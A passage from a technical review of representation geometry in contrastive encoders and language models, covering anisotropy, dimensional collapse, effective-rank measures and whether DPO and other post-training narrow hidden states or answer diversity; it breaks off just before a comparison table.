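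Anisotropy is common in text encoders and language models. Their vectors often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have very similar vectors. But vectors in a narrow cone can still use nearly all their dimensions. Suppose 128-dimensional vectors of length 1 share one large component, which gives random pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.9, and vary evenly along the other 127 directions. Subtracting the average vector removes the cone and leaves 127 dimensions in full use. It is also unclear whether anisotropy is bad. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a less even spread of vectors improved a language model's semantic performance, and another that recommends an even spread for image encoders.

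CLIP's modality gap has little effect on its loss. If every image vector contains one constant component, every text vector contains another, and everything else is perpendicular to both, then the constant components add the same number to every image-text similarity. InfoNCE depends only on the differences between similarities, so this number cancels. Shrinking the constant components would lower the loss only indirectly, by leaving more of each vector's fixed length for the parts that distinguish one caption from another.

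### Why negatives prevent complete collapse

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain the effect of negatives with two quantities. Write $f(x)$ for an input's vector, scaled to length 1, $x^{+}$ for its positive, and $y$ for another input drawn at random. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^{+})\|^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

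The alignment loss is low when matching inputs have nearby vectors. The uniformity loss is low when the vectors spread out over the sphere. As the number of negatives $K$ grows, InfoNCE turns into a sum of two terms with the same roles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} - \log K \;\longrightarrow\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_y\big[e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}\big]$$

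An encoder that maps everything to one vector has perfect alignment, so it would minimize a loss with the first term alone. Negatives give this solution a high loss. All $K+1$ similarities are equal, so the encoder identifies the positive only at chance, and the loss is $\log(K+1)$, or 10.4 for a CLIP batch. Wang and Isola also trained encoders directly on a weighted sum of the alignment and uniformity losses. When they weighted alignment too heavily, the encoder mapped every input to the same vector.

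The second term also discourages narrow cones when all inputs are of one kind, such as sentences, because it is at least the average similarity of two random inputs divided by $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.1, an average similarity of 0.9 makes the term at least 9, while vectors spread evenly over 128 dimensions reduce it to 0.39. Contrastive training is therefore a natural remedy for anisotropic sentence vectors.

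Dimensional collapse costs much less. The table gives the uniformity loss for vectors that spread evenly over part of a 128-dimensional space.

| Where the vectors lie | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|
| A single point | 0 |
| A circle (2 dimensions) | −1.58 |
| A sphere in 16 dimensions | −3.51 |
| A sphere in all 128 dimensions | −3.94 |

Using all 128 dimensions is best, but going from 16 to 128 lowers the loss by only 0.43. The gain is larger at low temperatures. In the limit formula above, the same step lowers the loss by 2.34 at a temperature of 0.1. Even so, negatives push embeddings away from a single point much more strongly than they push them to fill the last dimensions.

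Experiments agree with this account. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), encoders trained without negatives or any other safeguard stayed at a low rank on average across five random seeds. Adding a contrastive term raised the rank but did not stabilise it. An explicit penalty on uneven spread usually stabilised it, but failed in one set-up where another part of the loss favoured collapse more strongly.

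### Effective rank

Counting the dimensions in use requires a rule for directions along which the vectors vary only slightly. The strict mathematical rank counts every direction with any variation at all, so rounding errors alone can change it. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use a smooth alternative called effective rank. They stack the vectors into a matrix $Z$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Up to a tiny constant that avoids numerical problems,

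$$\text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The sum is the entropy of the shares $p_k$, and the exponential converts it into a number of dimensions. Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each, an entropy of log 4 and an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Their entropy is 0.708 and their effective rank is 2.03, although their strict rank is also 4.

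Another version subtracts the average vector first and computes the shares from squared singular values, which are proportional to variances. Squaring increases the largest direction's share. If the four skewed values came from centred vectors, this version would give 1.14 instead of 2.03.

The two measures can differ far more in real networks. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports both for the same intermediate hidden states of a healthy language model with 1,024 dimensions. RankMe was 120, while the variance-based effective rank was 1.06. Rescaling every token's vector to the same typical size raised the variance-based rank to 309, so a few very long vectors had probably dominated the variance. Figures from different formulas are not comparable, and a reader who did not know which formula produced the 1.06 would take it for near-total collapse.

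### Two causes of dimensional collapse

The uniformity loss is lowest when vectors use every dimension, so dimensional collapse must have another cause. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) analysed networks simple enough to solve and found two causes, strong augmentation and network depth.

For augmentation, they take a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, and train it on InfoNCE by gradient descent with very small steps. The weights then change according to

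$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{aug}})$$

$\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between separate inputs, and $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$ is the same covariance for differences between two augmented copies of one input. Negative pairs push separate inputs apart, which strengthens the weights along directions where the data vary, while positive pairs pull copies together, which weakens them along directions where augmentation adds variation.

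If the difference between the two covariances stays fixed, the weights along each of its principal directions grow or shrink exponentially. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in every direction, and augmentation adds 0.5 along one direction and 1.5 along another, so the net growth rates are 0.5 and −0.5. After 10 units of time, the weights along the first direction have grown 148-fold, and the weights along the second have shrunk to 0.7 per cent of their starting size. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs, where strong noise in eight of the dimensions made the corresponding weights vanish.

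For example, if random recolouring changes a photograph's colours more than colours differ between photographs, training removes colour from the representation. Designers often want this, but it hurts any later task that depends on colour. The proof does not cover deep nonlinear networks, where strong augmentation is harder to define.

Collapse from depth can happen even when augmentation is weak. Take two linear layers, $z = W_2 W_1 x$, and suppose the data vary more than the augmentation in every direction. A single layer would not collapse here. With two layers, training first brings them into alignment, so that the directions along which the first layer's output is strongest are also those to which the second layer responds most. Each aligned pair of singular values, $\sigma_1$ in the first layer and $\sigma_2$ in the second, then grows according to

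$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = q\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = q\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where $q$ is the excess of data variance over augmentation variance along that direction. Each layer's growth depends on how strong the other layer already is, so strong directions race ahead. If the layers are equally strong, the network's overall strength along a direction, $s = \sigma_1\sigma_2$, follows $ds/dt = 2qs^2$, with the solution $s(t) = s_0/(1 - 2q s_0 t)$.

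Two directions with $q = 1$ that start at strengths of 0.10 and 0.05 would grow at the same percentage rate in a single layer, so their ratio would stay at 2.

| Time | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 5.00 | 0.098 | 51 |

The weaker direction falls behind until it contributes almost nothing to the similarities, even though nothing pushes it down. The formula treats $q$ as constant, but in training $q$ changes as the encoder gets better at telling inputs apart, so the runaway growth eventually stops. In simulations, Jing and colleagues found more collapsed dimensions as they added layers, and a similar effect with standard nonlinearities between the layers.

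This mechanism depends on weights starting small and growing a lot during training. A pretrained network has already been through that phase, so the derivation does not directly predict the effect of a short fine-tuning run.

### What the projector absorbs

Jing and colleagues looked for collapse in a full-size network by training SimCLR for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Several singular values of the projector's 128-dimensional output fell almost to zero. The encoder's 2,048-dimensional output kept a much healthier spectrum, but it collapsed when they trained without a projector.

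They measured the damage with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations. Every run used the same type of encoder.

| Set-up during training | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear projector with two layers | 66.5 |
| DirectCLR | 62.7 |
| Linear projector with one layer | 61.1 |
| Linear projector that can only rotate its input | 52.2 |
| No projector | 51.5 |

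A projector that only rotates its input barely helps, which fits the theory. The last encoder layer can learn any rotation itself, so a linear projector matters only through how much it scales each direction. Because training makes the projector low-rank anyway, Jing and colleagues replaced it in DirectCLR with a fixed low-rank one that passes only part of the representation to the loss.

DirectCLR applies the contrastive loss to only part of the encoder's output vector. The rest gets no direct gradient but still carries useful information. A linear probe reached 62.7 per cent accuracy on the whole vector, compared with 47.9 on the trained part alone. The extra information comes through skip connections, which copy the output of an earlier layer into the final vector, and that earlier layer does receive gradients. Choosing a new random part to train at each step lowered accuracy to 43.0 per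 cent, so the split has to stay fixed. DirectCLR beats a trainable linear projector but not a nonlinear one, whose advantage the linear theory doesn't fully explain.

Manna and colleagues found that, on three image datasets, removing the projector collapsed the encoder's last layer but left the spectrum of the layer before it almost unchanged. With a projector, the low singular values appeared in the projector's last layer. Rank therefore drops mostly in whichever layer feeds the contrastive loss. Representations taken from before the projector exclude that layer, which helps explain why they work better in later tasks. A penalty on the weights of the last layer alone raised SimCLR's accuracy by more than one point on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and outperformed a similar penalty on the whole network.

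In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) instead have the encoder output a probability distribution for each image, and penalise that distribution's distance from a uniform distribution over the sphere. They report less dimensional collapse and classification accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the ordinary methods.

### Whether low rank is harmful

There is a simple argument that low-rank representations limit a linear classifier. From representations of rank $R$, the classifier can produce outputs of rank at most $R+1$. If there are many more classes than that, a linear regression onto the class labels must leave some error. Once the rank exceeds the number of classes, raising it further no longer helps with this limit.

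Garrido and colleagues tested the link between rank and accuracy on 110 models from five training methods and on 11 datasets. Within a method, a higher effective rank generally went with better accuracy. They also used RankMe to choose settings such as temperature and learning rate without labels. On average, the resulting accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower than when they chose settings by labelled ImageNet accuracy. But they describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. For one method, the model that best recognised types of car did not have the highest rank. They also warn against using RankMe to compare different methods.

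*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) confirmed this warning by comparing 260 vision models with different architectures and training methods. The rank correlation between RankMe and linear-probe accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 over six datasets. Dividing RankMe by the length of each model's vectors gave correlations between −0.55 and 0.01, so some of the original correlation may exist only because models with longer vectors tend to be better. These findings rule out effective rank as a general score for encoders, but they don't contradict the earlier result, which concerned runs of one method and the projector's output.

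In the same comparison, the most reliable predictor was low intrinsic dimension, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) used a different estimator and found a stronger correlation of about −0.8 across 33 models. Low intrinsic dimension is compatible with high effective rank, so these results don't show that collapse is good. Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, and that surface may be curved. A helix, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but extends along all three directions of space. A good encoder can likewise place its images on a low-dimensional surface that curves through many dimensions.

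Correlations across finished models cannot show the effect of deliberately raising the rank. *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (Thayani, 2026) tested this with a small image network trained to reproduce the vectors of a CLIP encoder. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, averaged over three runs. Effective rank here is the variance-based version.

| Training objective | Effective rank | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
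|---|---|---|
| Match CLIP's vectors | 16.8 | 72.2 |
| The same plus InfoNCE | 40.8 | 54.2 |
| The same plus a contrastive loss that uses class labels | 8.0 | 71.7 |

InfoNCE more than doubled the effective rank but lowered accuracy by 18 points. It treats two different pictures of cats as negatives, so it pushes apart images that the network had correctly grouped. In the 16 leading dimensions, the share of variance that separated the classes fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The label-based loss, which treats all images of a class as positives, halved the rank with almost no loss of accuracy. Its effective rank of 8 is close to the nine dimensions that ten evenly spaced classes span.

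With 100 classes, the same label-based loss compressed too much. Raising its temperature from 0.05 to 1.0 increased the effective rank from 16 to 32 and the accuracy from 24 to 34 per cent, still below the 41 per cent that plain vector matching achieved. The networks were small and the work comes from one independent researcher, but the combined results make sense, because compression is harmless until it removes distinctions the task needs, and extra dimensions help only if they contain such distinctions.

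Rank can also rise while an encoder loses something it had learned. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) generated images from three known factors, two for shape and one for intensity, and tracked how well a linear readout could recover them during training. The encoders were trained with LeJEPA, which pulls matching views together and prevents collapse by pushing the vectors towards a normal distribution instead of using negatives. In nine of ten runs, the readout suddenly got worse and never fully recovered, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. The checkpoint with the highest RankMe had a median $R^2$ shortfall of 0.21 relative to the best checkpoint, where $R^2$ is the share of variation in the factors that the readout explains. The encoders were small. Training with SimCLR's loss failed on these images, so it remains unknown whether contrastive training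 has the same problem.

A similar mismatch appears in language models. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* compares training runs that branch from a common starting point. RankMe rose by about 2 in healthy runs, and by 96 to 109 in runs that continued on duplicated data. When the learning rate was too high, RankMe fell in all three runs, but RankMe computed after subtracting the average vector rose in two of them.

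## Whether preference training narrows a model's representations

In the most direct test so far, DPO raised the effective rank of a language model's hidden states, meaning that they used more dimensions. If DPO shared the faults of contrastive encoder training, the rank should have fallen. Several other papers report some kind of narrowing, but their measurements cover different quantities, layers and tokens.

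### Why a pairwise loss might lower rank

A preference pair affects the loss only through its margin. If many pairs differ in the same few ways, such as length or layout, their updates share a large component, and training may stretch the hidden states along a few directions. Effective rank would then fall even if variance did not shrink in any direction. Suppose hidden states vary equally along 100 directions, so their effective rank is 100. If training multiplies the variance along one direction by 100 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the variance-based effective rank drops to about 20.

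Research on encoders also gives a reason to expect the reverse. Negatives push inputs apart, so rank tends to rise during contrastive image training as the network learns one direction after another. This is consistent with the dimensional collapse that Jing and colleagues found at the end of training, because rank can rise throughout training and still end up well below the maximum. We therefore can't infer from the analogy with contrastive learning even whether preference training raises or lowers rank.

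### Effective rank through post-training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. For post-training, they used Tülu 3.1 8B, which was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They reran the published SFT and DPO stages with the original settings to get checkpoints from within each stage.

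They represent each text by the last layer's hidden state at the last token, from which the model predicts the next token, and compute the effective rank of these vectors over thousands of texts. They call this measure RankMe, but it is the variance-based version, so its values are not comparable with those of Garrido and colleagues. As a check, they also measure how fast the variance falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest.

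Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. The fall-off in variance became slower under SFT and DPO and steeper under RLVR, consistent with the changes in rank. The rise during DPO contradicts the simple prediction that preference training narrows representations, but the result comes from a single training recipe, and the paper shows the size of the changes only in graphs.

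Li and colleagues attribute the rise in rank under DPO to its contrastive form, since rank also rises in SimCLR. But rank also rose during SFT, which uses no negatives, so the contrast between answers may contribute little to the rise. Training the same model on the chosen answers alone, for the same number of steps, would help show whether the contrast matters.

A higher effective rank doesn't necessarily mean a better model. During pretraining, rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again while the models kept improving. Across the pretraining checkpoints of six models, the correlation between effective rank and accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was between −0.6 and −0.9. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* also found a large rise in rank in models that were getting worse.

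The variance along a direction also does not indicate how useful it is. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions of OLMo 2 7B's representations, SciQ accuracy fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent. Accuracy was 96.6 per cent when they removed only those ten. The model evidently relies on many low-variance directions, to which variance-based effective rank gives little weight.

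### Robustness and rare solutions

Li and colleagues link the rise under SFT and DPO to a closer fit to the training data and poorer robustness on other data. The experiment behind this link used SFT but not DPO. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from successive points in pretraining on the chosen answers from Anthropic-HH, a set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH examples, but their loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions and answers, stayed level or rose slightly.

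They also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on AlpacaFarm and used a judge model to compare the two resulting chat models. As pretraining went on, the win rate of the version fine-tuned on Anthropic's data fell from 14 to 9 per cent, while the effective rank of the starting checkpoints rose. More pretraining therefore makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, but it also changes much besides rank, so the result doesn't show that a higher rank caused the sensitivity. It also doesn't show that DPO has the same effect.

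For RLVR, the measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A high $k$ gives credit for rare solutions. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, it has a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 256. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR raised pass@16 above that of the DPO model it started from, but lowered pass@256. RLVR had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but less likely to solve some that it had solved only occasionally.

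Effective rank fell over the same steps. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher rank helps a model search more widely, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational. RLVR also sharpens the model's probabilities directly, which would reduce pass@256 whether or not the rank changed.

### Why the weights can keep their spectrum

In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) looked at weights instead of hidden states. They compared models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, across 12 training sequences whose methods included SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. For each of seven weight matrices in every layer, they computed the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies its inputs along different directions. The cosine similarity between a matrix's singular values before and after training exceeded 0.9999 at every stage.

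That measure can stay close to 1 even when dimensions are lost. The lists (100, 1, 1) and (100, 0, 0) also have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although the second has lost two of its three dimensions. But Qi and colleagues also report that the effective rank of the matrices stayed stable, so the weights probably kept their spectrum.

This doesn't mean that the hidden states kept theirs. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$, the covariance of its outputs is

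$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = W\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,W^{\top}$$

so the spread of the outputs depends on how the strong directions of $W$ line up with the directions in which the inputs vary. Take a layer with singular values 10 and 1, and two inputs with standard deviations 10 and 1. If the layer multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by 10, both outputs have a standard deviation of 10 and the effective rank is 2. If it multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1, the standard deviations are 100 and 1, and the variance-based effective rank is 1.001. The singular values of $W$ are the same in both cases.

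Post-training seems to work mostly through this kind of realignment. Qi and colleagues split each weight update into three parts: one that rescales the original singular values, one that mixes the original directions, and one that adds directions the original matrix did not use. They then removed the rescaling part and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. For 24 of the 25 post-training stages that had improved scores on these benchmarks, the average score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's.

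The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, lost 20.3 points without the rescaling part and often got stuck reconsidering its answers. The DPO stage of Zephyr, an open chat model, was not among the 25 because it had not raised the mathematics average by the required one point.

The finding about weights is evidence against the simple view that preference training flattens the weight matrices themselves. It is compatible with the rise in activation rank under DPO, but would be equally compatible with a fall.

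### How far DPO moves representations

DPO may change representations less than SFT does, in which case any change in rank would be small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared the two methods by training Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repeating itself and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they identified a few dozen feed-forward units whose activity predicted it, then found the subspace that held most of the variation in those units while the behaviour occurred. An overlap score compares this subspace before and after training, and ranges from 1 if it is unchanged to 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal.

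The overlap, averaged over the two behaviours and both directions of training, was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT, corresponding to average angles of about 8 and 25 degrees. Applying DPO after SFT did not restore the subspace. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structures behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses its existing structures.

DPO also changed the behaviour less, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On one sycophancy score, the SFT run meant to increase sycophancy finished at 0.886 and the one meant to reduce it at 0.442. The corresponding DPO runs finished close together, at 0.370 and 0.342. Some of the stability under DPO may therefore reflect weak training. The overlap score also compares subspaces with equal numbers of dimensions, so it measures how far a subspace moves and can't detect a loss of rank.

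Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked how much of such a shift would appear between two runs of the same recipe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They built a graph linking features that were active together in two layers of Qwen3 1.7B, and trained four models with SFT and four with DPO. The distances below are the share of links that two graphs do not have in common, after 29 training steps.

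| Training | Distance from the starting model | Distance between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |

SFT changed the graph much more than its own runs differed from one another, while DPO changed it barely more than a new random seed did. The DPO training was light, with a tenth of the learning rate used for SFT, so the result may not hold for a full preference-training stage.

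In the released Tülu 3 models, the DPO stage changed the graph considerably, though less than the SFT stage did. The graphs before and after DPO had a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for SFT and 0.91 to 0.96 for two versions of the RLVR stage. Only one model per stage was released, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary across repeat runs.

Chen and colleagues also found that several apparent signs of narrowing were already present before post-training. In the Qwen graph, the top 1 per cent of active features accounted for 42.7 per cent of the total weight, and light reinforcement learning hardly changed this. A researcher who examined only the trained model could easily mistake this concentration for an effect of training.

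### The case for narrowing

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* makes the most direct claim that preference training narrows representations. In it, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small open models through several successive stages and measured the hidden states on the same 12,000 texts after each one. They report that preference optimisation increases anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to crowd around a shared direction, "because it directly increases relative preference margins". Their evidence is a colour-coded chart with no printed values.

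The stage-by-stage figures for Qwen2.5 1.5B do not include a preference-training stage. Effective rank here is a fraction of the available dimensions, and the future score measures how well the model learns a new task from a small, fixed amount of training.

| After | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Future score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
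| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |

Every stage is SFT, so if the figures are right, they show narrowing without any pairwise loss. The explanation for preference training is also incomplete. A larger margin means that the scores of chosen and rejected answers are further apart, which doesn't by itself crowd hidden states together. Anisotropy can also rise without any loss of dimensions when all vectors shift the same way, as in the CLIP and cone examples.

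These figures warrant caution. Hidden states that use 74 per cent of their dimensions would be unusual. In the healthy model from *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, the variance-based figure was close to zero before every vector was rescaled and only 30 per cent afterwards. Liu and colleagues use the variance-based formula but describe no such rescaling. Several of their tables also list planned checks and the evidence each would need, instead of results.

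Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, report a different kind of narrowing, which they call neuron collapse. A neuron here is one column of a weight matrix, and the columns collapse when they point in similar directions. The measure is hyperspherical energy:

$$\text{HE}(W) = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{\|\hat{w}_i - \hat{w}_j\|}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the $i$-th column scaled to length 1. Two columns at a right angle are 1.41 apart and contribute 0.71 to each of their terms in the sum. At an angle of 10 degrees they are 0.17 apart and contribute 5.7.

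SFT lowered this energy and DPO raised it in the attention query and value weights of the first two layers. The rise was larger for small $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model. An earlier version of the work, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reported the rise in some middle and high layers instead.

This is consistent with the finding that singular values stay the same, because mixing the columns of a matrix by a rotation changes the angles between them without changing any singular value. It also doesn't show that activations lose rank, because their rank depends on the inputs too.

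Yang and colleagues then designed a version of DPO that can only rotate the columns together and change their lengths, which keeps the angles between them constant. On Mistral 7B, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.4 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for ordinary DPO, and its answers were 23 per cent shorter. Restricting the updates does not by itself explain the gain, since DPO with low-rank adapters also restricts them and had a win rate of only 6.2 per cent. But the rotation method differs from both in other ways besides preserving the angles, so the crowding of columns may be a side effect of DPO's problems rather than their cause.

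Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) report in *SPINAL* that representations contract in roughly the last ten layers of five models trained with DPO. For each of 64 prompts, they average the hidden states over all tokens, then fit a curve to the singular values of the resulting matrix. The curve's one parameter, $\alpha$, rises in the late layers after DPO, which they interpret as stronger concentration in a few directions.

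It is unclear whether that is correct, because the paper gives two conflicting definitions of $\alpha$. The abstract defines $\alpha$ as the rate at which singular values decay, so a higher $\alpha$ means fewer dimensions in use. The method section fits the $k$-th singular value to $k^{-1/\alpha}$, so a higher $\alpha$ means slower decay. If $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 2 under this formula, the tenth singular value grows from 10 to 32 per cent of the first, and the representation expands. Readers can't tell whether the late layers contracted or expanded without knowing which definition produced the numbers.

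It is also unclear whether preference training mainly changes late layers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which tested a single pair of models on a small dataset, found the effect concentrated in layer 8, in the middle of the network. *GRAFT* compared four pairs of models before and after preference training and found the main change at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the architecture.

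### How much the studies conflict

| Study | Quantity | Tokens and layers | Result for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank of hidden states | Last token, last layer | Rises |
| Qi and colleagues | Singular values of weights | No tokens; every layer | Almost unchanged |
| Wang and colleagues | Movement of a behaviour's subspace | Selected feed-forward units, while the behaviour occurs | Less than under SFT |
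| Liu and colleagues | Anisotropy of hidden states | Prompt and answer tokens, many layers | Rises, no value printed |
| Yang and colleagues | Angles between weight columns | No tokens; first two layers | Columns crowd together |
| Das and colleagues | Decay of singular values of hidden states | Average over a prompt's tokens, last ten layers | Direction unclear |

These DPO results can all be true at once. A model's weight columns can crowd together in the first two layers while its final hidden states spread over more dimensions. Hidden states can also gain a common direction and still vary along more of the others. The only likely contradiction among them is between the rise in effective rank in Tülu and the contraction in late layers, and it disappears if the second definition of $\alpha$ is used.

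The disagreement about SFT is more serious, because effective rank rises in one study and falls in the other. The two used different models and training data, and Liu and colleagues mostly trained small low-rank adapters instead of all the weights. They also measured tokens throughout each text rather than only the last one. A model could adopt a uniform style over the course of an answer, which would lower rank across all tokens, while its last-token states separate different texts better than before. Computing both measures on the same checkpoints would test this explanation.

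On present evidence, DPO on a recipe like Tülu's probably does not lower effective rank. The question remains open for reward models, where the argument for collapse is strongest, because none of these six studies measured them.

### Loss of variety in answers

Users may notice a different kind of narrowing, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time they repeat a prompt. This can happen without any loss of effective rank, which measures how hidden states vary across different texts, not how answers vary across repeated attempts at one prompt. A model that had memorised a single answer to each of 10,000 prompts would never vary its answer to any of them, but its hidden states would still have to differ between prompts.

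The variety of a model's output also depends on the scale of its vectors, which effective rank does not measure. Doubling every vector that enters the output layer leaves effective rank unchanged but doubles the differences between token scores. If there are two candidate tokens with scores one unit apart, the doubling changes their probabilities from 73 and 27 per cent to 88 and 12 per cent.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show how preference training can remove variety even in a model that has no hidden states. They study IPO (identity preference optimization), a close relative of DPO whose best solution has a simple formula:

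$$\pi^{*}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\beta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $\mu_j$ is how often answer $j$ appears in the comparisons. In this notation a large $\beta$ means a weak pull towards the reference model, the opposite of its meaning in DPO.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, and judges prefer the first 70 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 5$, one round of training multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e$, or 2.72, and brings its share to 73 per cent, close to the judges' 70. If each trained model then becomes the reference for the next round, the share reaches 88 per cent after two rounds, 95 after three and 99.3 after five, even though the judges would still choose the second answer 30 per cent of the time.

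The choice of comparison data also matters when there are more than two answers. If the preferences follow a consistent order and meet a further structural condition, drawing more of the comparisons from the better answers widens the gap between the leading candidates. Models that generate their own training data automatically draw more from the better answers as they improve. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of such training can drive the entropy of the answers towards zero when updates are large. If the preferences are cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model can instead oscillate between answers. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings that keep the process stable.

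A single round can be enough if the restraint is weak. In the earlier bullet-point example, training with DPO's own $\beta$ set to 0.1 raised the share of bulleted answers above 99.9 per cent, although 20 per cent of the chosen answers in the data had no bullets.

In studies that measured both, output variety and effective rank have tended to fall together. During RLVR on Tülu 3.1, pass@256 and effective rank both fell. In the SFT sequence that Liu and colleagues report, effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and the entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 4.34 to 3.21. A short extra round of training on general instruction data partly restored both, to 0.64 and 3.67.

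Neither case isolates the effect of DPO. If DPO makes answers more uniform, as theory suggests it can, the rise in effective rank in Tülu would mean that preference training can reduce the diversity of a model's answers without reducing the effective rank of its representations. Sampling many answers per prompt from the DPO checkpoints on which Li and colleagues measured rank would test this directly.

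## Falling likelihoods and shared shifts in hidden states

Like effective rank, the preference loss can look healthy while a model's answers get worse, because it depends only on differences between scores. If training adds the same amount to every answer's score, the loss does not change.

### Changes that do not affect the loss

For InfoNCE, adding a constant $c$ to every similarity multiplies each exponential by $e^{c/\tau}$, and this factor cancels:

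$$\frac{e^{(s^{+}+c)/\tau}}{e^{(s^{+}+c)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{(s^{-}_k+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s^{-}_k/\tau}}$$

In DPO, the constant cancels in the margin, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. The loss therefore has equal and opposite gradients on the chosen and rejected scores, and does not constrain their average. More preference data of the same kind would not constrain it either.

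Encoders with unit-length vectors can drift only a little in this way, because their cosine similarities are bounded. The drift also usually raises the loss, because it shrinks the differences between similarities. If a component common to all vectors takes up 90 per cent of their squared length, only 10 per cent is left to distinguish one input from another, and a difference of 0.8 between two similarities shrinks to 0.08.

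Language models have no comparable limit, since a log-probability can fall indefinitely. Llama models rescale the last hidden state before the output layer, but learned weights then stretch it again, and the output layer's vectors have no fixed length. Log-probabilities can therefore still fall by tens of units per token.

The table compares two possible results of training at $\beta = 0.1$ for the earlier pair of answers, which have log-probabilities of −40 and −45 under the reference model.

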